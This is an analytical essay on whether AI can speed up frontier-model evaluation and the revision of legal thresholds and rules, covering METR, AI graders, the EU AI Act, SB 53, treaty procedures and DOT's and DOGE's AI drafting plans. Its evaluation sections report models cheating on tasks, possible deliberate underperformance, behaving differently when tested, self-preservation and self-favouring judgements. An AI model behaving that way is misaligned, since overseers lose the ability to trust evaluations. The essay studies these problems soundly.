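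METR leaves more of the decision to people. Language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious runs, but only people decide whether to change a score. In the GPT-5 evaluation, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose.

Testers can waste fewer runs by having AI read transcripts while other runs continue, so the reading also doesn't prolong the testing. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared AI agents on nine sets of tests, researchers used AI to read the logs and found a major bug in one agent's scaffold. That agent's runs had already finished by then, so they had to drop the results.

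AI readers also depend on the material they are given. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a model's actions alone can show what it is capable of, but recognising cheating also requires the full instructions and constraints. An agency that receives only a developer's summary of the logs therefore cannot make up for the missing information by using a better AI reader.

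### Whether AI graders share the faults of the models they grade

An AI grader may have the same blind spots as the model it grades, especially if one company trained both. This could have affected Bloom's main comparison, because Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played them out and judged the results, and several of the 16 models tested were also Claude models. One of the four behaviours tested was a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally.

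The usual reply is that testers can check graders on cases where they already know the answer. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers also secretly instructed models to show ten odd traits and checked whether Bloom could tell the altered models from ordinary ones. It succeeded with nine. The tenth was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

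These are good results, though weaker than they look. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two models that came top. And correlation measures only the order of the scores, so a judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still have a correlation of 1, even though many more transcripts would reach the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly answer this by showing that Opus 4.1 and people agreed well about which scores were very high or very low.

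Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, gave AI readers the harder job of finding faults in the tests themselves. The readers looked for leaked answers, broken tools, tasks a model could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. They found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human spot checks would probably have missed. But they missed others, and their accuracy varied substantially between benchmarks, types of fault and models. The people who checked the final results could see the AI readers' reports, so they may have repeated some of their errors.

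Mohl and colleagues also show that even a poor reader can be useful if it is cheap to run. Suppose a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a person notices it 80% of the time. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. An AI reader that notices the fault only half the time needs about 120 transcripts to give the same assurance, but having it read the extra 45 costs very little.

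The objection about shared faults is strongest here, because the calculation assumes that the reader's misses are random. A reader that never recognises a certain kind of fault will not find it in 120 transcripts or in 12,000. Adding more graders has the same weakness. If three graders each miss one case in five, and their misses are independent, fewer than one case in a hundred will get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, one in five will still get through. Graders from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes, although many have learned from similar text.

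Testers also tend to check the transcripts that an AI reader flags more than the ones it doesn't. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, researchers validated their AI reader by examining a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This shows how often the flags were right, but someone has to read unflagged transcripts to learn how many faults the reader missed. BenchGuard, an automated auditor that Mohl and colleagues discuss, found 83.3% of the known faults in a scientific benchmark without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. The gain may be a single fault, because 10 and 11 out of 12 give those percentages.

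Known cases therefore answer the objection well for familiar faults but poorly for unfamiliar ones, since the answer key cannot include a fault that nobody has recognised. Human graders have the same limitation, and some of the faults in the benchmark study were difficult or impossible for human reviewers to find without help. The objection is a good reason to use graders from several developers and to keep people reading a random sample, but not to go back to reading everything by hand.

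### What stays slow

Some tests need human participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial of how much a newer model speeds up research. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. AI can help analyse such a trial but cannot shorten it much, because the trial measures the participants' time.

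Laboratory tests would be slower still. To find out whether a model helps an untrained person with dangerous biology, testers may have to recruit novices, train supervisors and wait for experiments to finish. A written quiz is faster, but it does not show whether the novice could do the lab work.

Long tasks also need human baselines, which are records of how long skilled people take. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt takes 32 hours, the total is 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks for one person. Enough specialists working in parallel could finish in about a week, so the main difficulty is finding and paying them. If the tasks have to lengthen as fast as METR's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, the same number of tasks will need about ten times as many hours a year later.

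Agreeing on what a score means for policy may be the slowest step. Somebody has to decide whether a 10% rate of self-preserving behaviour in invented scenarios is a reason to delay a release. The score also depends on choices that seem technical. When Gupta and colleagues changed how long the evaluating model could reason, the ranking of four Claude models by self-favouring changed considerably, although Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always the least biased. To act on such a score, officials would also have to agree on the settings.

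In Bloom's test of flattery, the AI-written report on the ordinary model described its flattery as "significant", while the one on the altered model described it as "systematic". An official who read only one of these reports would probably struggle to tell whether the researchers had altered that model.

Faster tools help most with tests of a model's behaviour, where they can replace weeks of building tests and reading results. They help least with tests of what people can do with a model, which matters for governance because those tests bear most directly on whether the model would help someone cause serious harm.

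### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

One reason for Kinniment and colleagues' November warning is that models keep becoming too capable for the existing tasks to measure. The tasks behind METR's original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. In January METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that those tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has since had to add harder ones.

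Measurements also become less reliable when a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks. Its 50% horizon then lies at or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones.

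The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates some of them because it has no reliable record of people completing those tasks. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This matters to a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do a week's work unaided.

Testing is also difficult because much important work has no answer that a computer can check. Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, partly because developers can train them on problems with checkable answers. They still did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test, which makes results harder to interpret.

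AI can reduce some of these difficulties by writing more tasks and reading longer transcripts. But testers have to confirm that the new tasks measure something real, and for the hardest tasks they may need the specialists they are short of. As of May, METR had not yet published time horizons for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it cited limited capacity as one reason for such gaps.

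### Signs that faster testing has become worse testing

Poor testing is hard to spot from a published pass rate alone, so a report should also give the share of runs with refusals, broken tools or suspected cheating. If those figures disappear from reports as testing speeds up, the testers have probably stopped looking for these problems. The same is probably true if they read only the transcripts that AI has flagged, or if they replace the grader with a newer model without checking the new one on known cases.

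Another warning sign is a result that changes when testers swap one competent judge or auditor for another. A large change means the score partly measures the grader. Outsiders can also compare a model's official results with what users achieve with it in the weeks after release. If users with ordinary tools achieve much more than the testers did, the testers probably stopped elicitation too early.

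Corrections are harder to interpret. METR's correction in March was a sign of a careful organisation, and a tester that never corrects anything may not be checking. But if serious faults are more often found after the developer has released the model, the evaluation is finishing too early to inform the release decision.

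## Keeping legal thresholds up to date

A test result changes what a developer must do only if a rule ties a duty to it. The main laws on advanced AI base their duties on a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and a regulator can check it without running evaluations. But the threshold written into the law stays the same while the technology changes, so someone has to revise it. Revising it mostly means changing one number, so if AI can't speed that up, it has little chance of speeding up harder tasks.

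### Why computation thresholds age

*Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, classifies models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety testing. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. According to the National Law Review, the law's strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

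In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier give two reasons for basing legal thresholds on computation, both of which weaken over time. Computation predicts a model's performance reasonably well, and it is so expensive that only wealthy companies can cross the threshold. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million.

Cheaper computation undermines the second. If the price halves, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $50 million, and the law starts to cover companies its drafters did not mean to burden. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months.

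Reasoning models use a lot of computation while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out, so two models with the same training computation can differ considerably in ability. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less training. A new model can therefore fall below a legal threshold based on training computation and still be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

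Raising the threshold spares small companies but lets more capable models through, and lowering it does the reverse. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, tried to protect small companies by covering only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but it would have missed capable models that need less computation. More recent proposals base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI research or computation.

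Article 51 provides a partial remedy by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power makes an outdated threshold less dangerous, but officials have to use it one model at a time.

### A revision under the EU AI Act

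Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", to reflect changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without the need for a new law. The procedure is in *Article 97*, on the same Commission website. The table shows the steps in a revision.

| Step | What sets its length | What AI could save |
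|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence about models | No deadline | Much of the testing and analysis |
| Consult experts from every member state | A duty to consult, with no set length | Preparation, but not the discussions |
| Draft the act | No deadline | Most of the work, though there is little of it |
| Take public feedback | Usually four weeks, by the Commission's own practice | Reading the replies, but not the waiting |
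| Decide to adopt it | The Commission's judgement | Very little |
| Let Parliament or the Council object | Three months, or six if either asks for longer | Some of the wait, if both finish their scrutiny early |

Article 97 sets a length only for the objection period, which can end early if the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) both tell the Commission they will not object. Three to six months is very fast for lawmaking. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double less than once in three months and about 1.7 times in six.

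AI could help most with gathering evidence for updating thresholds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. With tens of models near or above the threshold, that is roughly one person per model. Automated testing of the kind the UK AI Security Institute already uses would let a unit of this size compare many more models and see which ones a new threshold would cover.

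So far, though, testing and drafting have caused little of the delay. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵.

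A three-month objection period could have run almost four times in that year. Better evidence might have made it harder for the Commission to wait, but there was already wide agreement that the threshold was out of date. The remaining disagreement was partly about which companies the rules should cover, which testing can inform but not settle.

The EU amended other parts of the same law faster through full legislation, which is supposed to be the slower route. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025. Parliament voted for a compromise version on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026), and the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July, 231 days after the proposal. The regulation extended the delegated-act procedure to two more of the Commission's powers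 but did not change the threshold or the objection period. Bertuzzi had reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

A legal deadline for revising the threshold might help, but the Commission has missed other deadlines in the Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 but was published ten weeks late, on 10 July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A delay of that length is still much better than a year of waiting with no deadline.

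### California's annual review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions directly. The final version replaced this power with the department's annual report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

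Unlike the EU, California therefore has a regular prompt to review its threshold, but it has no quick way to change it. If a new kind of model appears just after one annual review, the next may be almost a year away, which is about 3.3 doublings at the current rate. With AI, the department could move from annual reports towards continuous monitoring and have a draft amendment ready the day it found a problem. Legislators would still have to find time for the amendment and vote on it, and they could go years without acting on the recommendation.

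### Treaties that can change without fresh ratification

Treaties are usually harder to amend than laws. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a full amendment must pass a special conference with no state voting against it, and then be ratified by every state that voted for it. A threshold in an AI treaty would soon be out of date under such rules. To avoid this problem, several treaties have an easier procedure for changing technical details.

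The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that deplete the ozone layer, and its members can tighten the limits on substances it already covers. The text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires six months' notice before the meeting that decides on an adjustment. Members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those who voted against it. It takes effect six months after the official notice unless the members choose another date, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adding a new substance, however, requires an amendment that states must ratify.

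The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* shows how long this takes in practice. Members adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and these took effect on 5 August 1996. The six months ran from the notice, which went out about two months after the meeting. Those two months, a quarter of the delay, were administrative, and an organisation with good AI tools could probably cut most of them.

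Shipping treaties go further and treat silence as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance. The International Maritime Organization explains that its early conventions required about two-thirds of member states to accept each amendment. As membership grew, an amendment could need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to come into force, and amendments took a long time to take effect. Under the 1974 safety convention, SOLAS, governments accept most technical amendments automatically unless enough of them object within a set period. According to the text on i-law, a legal database, that period is two years, or as little as one if two-thirds of the governments voting in the safety committee agree. An amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objecting governments' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

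An AI treaty could adapt this tonnage rule to count computing power instead of shipping. The countries with the most computing power would then have a veto, which would make them more likely to join but would also let one or two of them block any change.

Waiting periods matter more than voting rules for keeping pace with AI development. SOLAS allows at least a year for acceptance of an amendment, and a Montreal Protocol adjustment needs six months' notice and by default another six months before it takes effect. At the current doubling time, AI's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. AI help with drafting would not shorten these waiting periods. But some of them are only defaults, and the members of an AI treaty might accept much shorter ones, because a company can check a number against a new threshold faster than a shipowner can refit a fleet.

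### The Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Article XV sets a timetable for changing the list. A state sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. States then have another 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the official notice. The procedure takes about a year if no state objects, but a single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the members.

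States changed the list for the first time after someone poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The dates below come from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) and, for the last two stages, from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

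| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to a formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Evaluation and recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Wait for the conference to decide | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Official notice | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Wait for entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| **Total** | | **826** |

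The evaluation came on 14 December, day 59 of the 60 allowed, according to the text in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021). The Council made its recommendation on the last possible day.

Even if AI had eliminated all 316 days up to the Council's recommendation, the other 510 days would have remained. The process would have been about 1.6 times as fast, short of the factor of 2 needed to keep up with a doubled pace of development. The real saving would have been smaller, because the first stage included diplomacy as well as science. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in early July 2018, about two months after its head asked them to, but the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did not submit their proposal until October. An AI system with knowledge of the treaty could have told states in seconds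 that a change needed a formal request from a member. Kelle writes that some states did not fully appreciate this when they called for a change in April.

According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, and so off the list, because they feared exposing their sources and publicising a new class of weapon. Something similar could happen with AI if a government learns of a dangerous capability through intelligence and does not want to explain why a threshold should change.

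Russia's objection added about eight months. Russia had made a rival five-part proposal, which the Council rejected, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one part did not meet the criteria for the list. In April 2019 Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the first refused. In September it dropped the disputed part, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Faster negotiation might not have saved any time, because the conference was not due to meet until November. The delay also had some value, since the final list includes another Novichok agent and two families of chemicals called carbamates that were missing from the first proposal.

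Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal before these agents were listed, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not it is on the list. Only the duty to declare the agents and admit inspectors came late. A broad prohibition like this makes delays in updating a list much less dangerous. It is a good model for AI law, where every developer could have a general duty to prevent serious harm, and only those above a threshold would have to report and submit to tests.

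Lists can also go out of date almost at once. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a new nerve agent. According to Kelle, the agent combined features of several chemicals that states had just added to the list, but was not on the list.

### Rules that wait for AI

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a different approach, using automatability triggers, which are clauses that bring a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computation to train and that could substantially help an untrained person make a pathogen, by raising the chance of success by 50% or halving the cost. Testing whether a model could give that much help now relies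 heavily on human experts, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

Under the sample trigger, the bill would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could tell which models it covered. The system would have to meet four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of models that the law does not cover, and misses no more than 1% of those it does.
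- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

The figures are placeholders. The idea limits costs for every company the law covers, while a computation threshold is only meant to exempt the poorer ones. It also shows developers that there will be a market for compliance tools, so these tools may arrive sooner.

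O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger may bring a rule into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools that automate compliance. This seems fairly likely in their example, because a system that can judge whether a model would guide a novice through making a pathogen probably has to understand much of the same biology as the model. The danger and the means of detecting it may therefore come from the same generation of models. Lawmakers could set a date for the rule to take effect even if no tool is ready, but companies would then lose the guarantee of low compliance costs.

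O'Keefe and Frazier also expect it to be difficult to define and measure how much AI reduces compliance costs, and harder still to predict what companies will actually save. The error rates in the sample clause would also be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need it to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. That many separate examples are unlikely to exist. Testers could make variants of a few models, but a system that catches one variant will probably catch the others, so testing the variants would provide much weaker evidence than testing 300 independent models. Testers would also have to identify the dangerous models through the slow human trials that the system is meant to replace.

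The trigger also depends on an official's "reasonable discretion". A Secretary of Commerce who disliked the law could delay by repeatedly asking for better evidence, much as the European Commission has been able to wait.

A simpler way to make a threshold adjust itself is to set it in dollars instead of computing operations. As computation gets cheaper, $10 million buys more of it, so the sample bill's threshold rises in computing terms without any official having to approve the change. This keeps small companies exempt, but it also exempts steadily more capable models, and officials may not notice when the threshold has risen too far.

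### Oversight under each method

Frequent revision by the legislature gives elected officials the most control, but AI can speed up this method the least because every change needs a vote. Legislators who revised a threshold several times a year would probably have little time to examine each change, and companies would have more chances to lobby for exemptions. The clearest sign that this method is failing is a backlog of recommendations that the legislature has never voted on.

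Under delegated revision, legislators no longer approve each change and can only block it. The EU's version has fairly strong safeguards, since either Parliament or the Council can reject an act or revoke the Commission's power to issue them. But these safeguards work only if acts arrive slowly enough for someone to read them. If AI helped the Commission issue a revision every month, three would be open to objection at any time. Parliament might then let almost everything through, which would strengthen critics' argument that delegation weakens consent. AI could help members spot the changes that deserve attention, but relying only on the Commission's own tools for this would be unwise.

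Treaties vary more in how much control a state gives up. Under the Montreal Protocol a state can lose a vote and still be bound, and under SOLAS it needs many allies to block an amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any of its 193 members force a full decision, which protects each of them better but added eight months in the Novichok case. A state may accept losing a vote on the number in an AI threshold even if it would never let others decide what kinds of system the treaty covers. The Montreal Protocol already makes a similar distinction between tightening a limit and adding a substance.

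Self-adjusting rules receive the least oversight after they pass. The important decisions move to whoever chooses the measure, tests the tools and certifies the result, and some of those people may work for companies that sell compliance software. Legislators can keep some control by requiring regular independent checks and by making the rule expire unless they renew it. Without such checks, it is hard to tell whether a rule hasn't been triggered because the tools aren't ready or because the responsible official has stopped assessing them.

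## Analysing, drafting and consulting on rules

Most rules need pages of text and reasons, though changing a threshold may mean changing only one number. In the United States, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule with an explanation called a preamble, invites public comments, and then responds to them when it publishes the final rule. Opponents can sue, and under the Administrative Procedure Act a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means badly reasoned. AI can help write nearly every document in this process, but the time saved depends on how much of the process is writing.

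### The timetable of one rule

On 16 May 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) proposed a rule on its own rulemaking procedures. The rule mostly restored procedures that DOT had repealed in 2021, so it probably needed little new research. The dates below come from DOT's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) and two Chemical Facility Security News blog posts, *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking NPRM* (2025) and *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking Procedure Final Rule* (2026). The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies publish them.

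| Stage | Ended on | Days | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | 25 April 2025 | 31 | Help reviewers read and DOT reply |
| Wait for publication | 16 May 2025 | 21 | Very little |
| Public comment | 16 June 2025 | 31 | Help people write comments |
| Answering comments and finishing the text | 24 February 2026 | 253 | Sort comments, draft replies and revise the text |
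| White House review of the final rule | 24 March 2026 | 28 | Help reviewers read and DOT reply |
| Wait for publication | 27 April 2026 | 34 | Very little |
| Wait for the rule to take effect | 27 May 2026 | 30 | Help people prepare to comply |
| **Total** | | **428** | |

The table starts when the draft reached OIRA, 64 days after the new administration took office. Chemical Facility Security News described the rule as almost certainly an initiative of that administration. If so, the first draft took at most 64 days, and producing it instantly would have shortened the whole process by no more than about 13%.

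The longest stage, at eight months, came after the comment period. DOT received only 18 comments, most of them supportive, so reading and answering them can hardly explain the length. The rule probably spent much of that time waiting for officials who had other priorities. If AI had cut this stage to one day, the process from finished draft to legal effect would have been 2.4 times as fast, more than the factor of 2 needed to match a doubled pace of AI development. But this assumes that AI can eliminate the wait for officials as well as do the work.

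Analysis takes longer for more ambitious rules. Under DOT's current procedures (eCFR, *General rulemaking procedures*), staff are to commission studies for some rules if they lack data on costs and benefits. AI can search the existing literature quickly, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. Such work can take years. Environmental reviews of major federal projects, for example, took 1,675 days on average, according to a 2014 government report cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

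AI can also help officials compare policy options, but the results need to be treated with care. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) say in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and score AI legislation. They warn that the scores change with the prompt and the model, and that the value judgements behind them are rarely visible. A bill might score well because a model gives more weight to national security than to competition. Their own tool scores proposals on five published sets of criteria, so users can see the priorities and disagree with them.

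DOT's procedures call for comment periods of at least 30 days in general, and typically 60 for significant rules. AI does not seem to have shortened these periods. *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, from DOT's Federal Aviation Administration, lists five proposals published in August and September 2026, and their comment periods run from 30 to 61 days.

If DOT wants to support a final rule with technical information that it found after comments closed, it must let the public comment on that information too, which can add another round of consultation. This would matter a great deal for rules about AI. At METR's current rate, AI's time horizon doubles more than twice in 253 days, so an agency finishing a rule would often want to cite newer test results. If AI helped the agency find and analyse those results faster, it would more often have to choose between consulting again and relying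 on old evidence.

An agency can try to skip consultation, but this may not save time. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued an interim rule without first taking comments, and opponents sued. HUD then turned the rule into an ordinary proposal, with comments open from 13 March to 27 April. Nothing suggests that HUD used AI for this rule, but faster drafting would not have shortened the 45-day comment period.

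Lawsuits can take longer than all the earlier stages. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission published a rule requiring merging companies to hand over more documents. Challengers argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and reasoned badly. A federal court ruled in February 2026, 15 months after publication (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). AI could help both sides write their briefs, but the court would still have to hear and decide the case.

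### The Department of Transportation's Gemini plan

The most ambitious known attempt to draft federal rules with AI is DOT's plan to use Google's Gemini. The investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026. More than 100 staff had watched a demonstration the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

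Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Having Gemini write 90% of the text instantly would make the writing ten times as fast only if the remaining 10% were no harder than the rest, but it may contain most of the difficult work. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", although courts look there for the agency's reasons.

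The 30-day target also leaves little time for review. DOT's procedures give its offices seven days to comment on a draft and the drafters another 14 days to respond. If everyone used the full time, nine days would remain for analysis, drafting, legal checks and the Secretary's approval. If DOT met the target for a rule that used to take a year to draft, and the later stages still took 428 days, the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast.

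Staff objected mainly to the quality. Rule writers told ProPublica that their work requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Zerzan said he wanted a rule that was "good enough" and spoke of "flooding the zone". The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find mistakes.

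A DOT employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished at the time. DOT has not publicly identified any published rule as drafted with Gemini, so outsiders cannot compare the timetable for such a rule with an ordinary one. The 20-minute and 30-day figures are therefore an official's expectations rather than measurements.

DOT has since written some safeguards into its AI policy. The version dated 26 August (Department of Transportation, 2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final document. That would rule out the crudest form of the plan, in which staff only proofread, but the policy does not require that staff have enough time to do the review.

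### DOGE's plan to rescind half of all federal rules

Repealing rules should be easier to automate than writing them, since much of the job is finding text to remove. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, proposed using an AI tool to examine more than 200,000 federal regulations and help eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *DOGE’s “Deregulation” AI Tool Aims to Slash 50% of Federal Regulations* (2025). DOGE's presentation credited the tool with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the Department of Housing and Urban Development and with writing all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Geek News Central's *DOGE has built an AI tool aiming to cut 50% of federal* (2025).

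FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes documents about SweetREX, a tool that would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each HUD rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. However, the instructions treated elimination as "the default case" and asked staff to write down their reasons if they disagreed, so a tired reviewer could approve a deletion by doing nothing.

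DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. It estimated that analysing more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. But 36 hours allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is plausible only if nearly all of them are copies. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. If that is right, DOGE may have understated how much time AI could save on comments. Even so, saving several weeks would not cut a 14-month process by 90%.

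The mass repeal has not happened. The administration reported 646 deregulatory actions in its first eight months, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and most of those removed text that was already obsolete. One action can remove many rules, so these figures cannot be compared directly with DOGE's target of 100,000 rules. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that the administration had eliminated only a handful of major rules after more than a year.

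The GW Regulatory Studies Center attributes part of the difficulty to politics, since companies sometimes defend rules they publicly oppose because the cost of complying keeps out competitors. AI can identify such a rule in seconds, but that does little to settle whether the government should repeal it. FedScoop's source could not tell whether SweetREX's recommendations had led to any change in HUD's rules, so no published result supports DOGE's claim of a 90% saving.

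### Human review as a bottleneck

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks agencies should use AI only as fast as people can check it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) compares language models to diligent junior staff. The models can review literature, explain competing views, attack a draft's weak points and summarise comments. But they also make confident mistakes and tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a responsible official has to review what they write, and the number of officials with time to do this limits how fast the work can go.

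If lawyers can't check draft rules as fast as they are generated, generating them faster only lengthens the queue for review. As a rough example, at 20 minutes per draft, one person could generate 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needed a week to check each one against the relevant statutes and cases, that day's drafts would occupy 24 lawyers for a week.

Ascher also argues that an agency should not use AI for a task if checking the output takes about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. A lawyer can easily check a claim that a rule fits one court decision by reading the decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent is much harder, because the lawyer would have to look for cases that the AI missed.

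One can make the test slightly stricter by counting failures. Let *d* be the hours a person needs to do a task, *c* the hours needed to check an AI's version, and *e* the share of AI versions that fail and need redoing by hand. AI saves time on average only if

c + e × d < d, or c < (1 − e) × d

If a task takes ten hours by hand and one AI version in five fails, using AI saves time only if checking takes less than eight hours. Better models fail less often, but checking takes just as long unless officials find a quicker way to do it, so better models alone do not remove the bottleneck.

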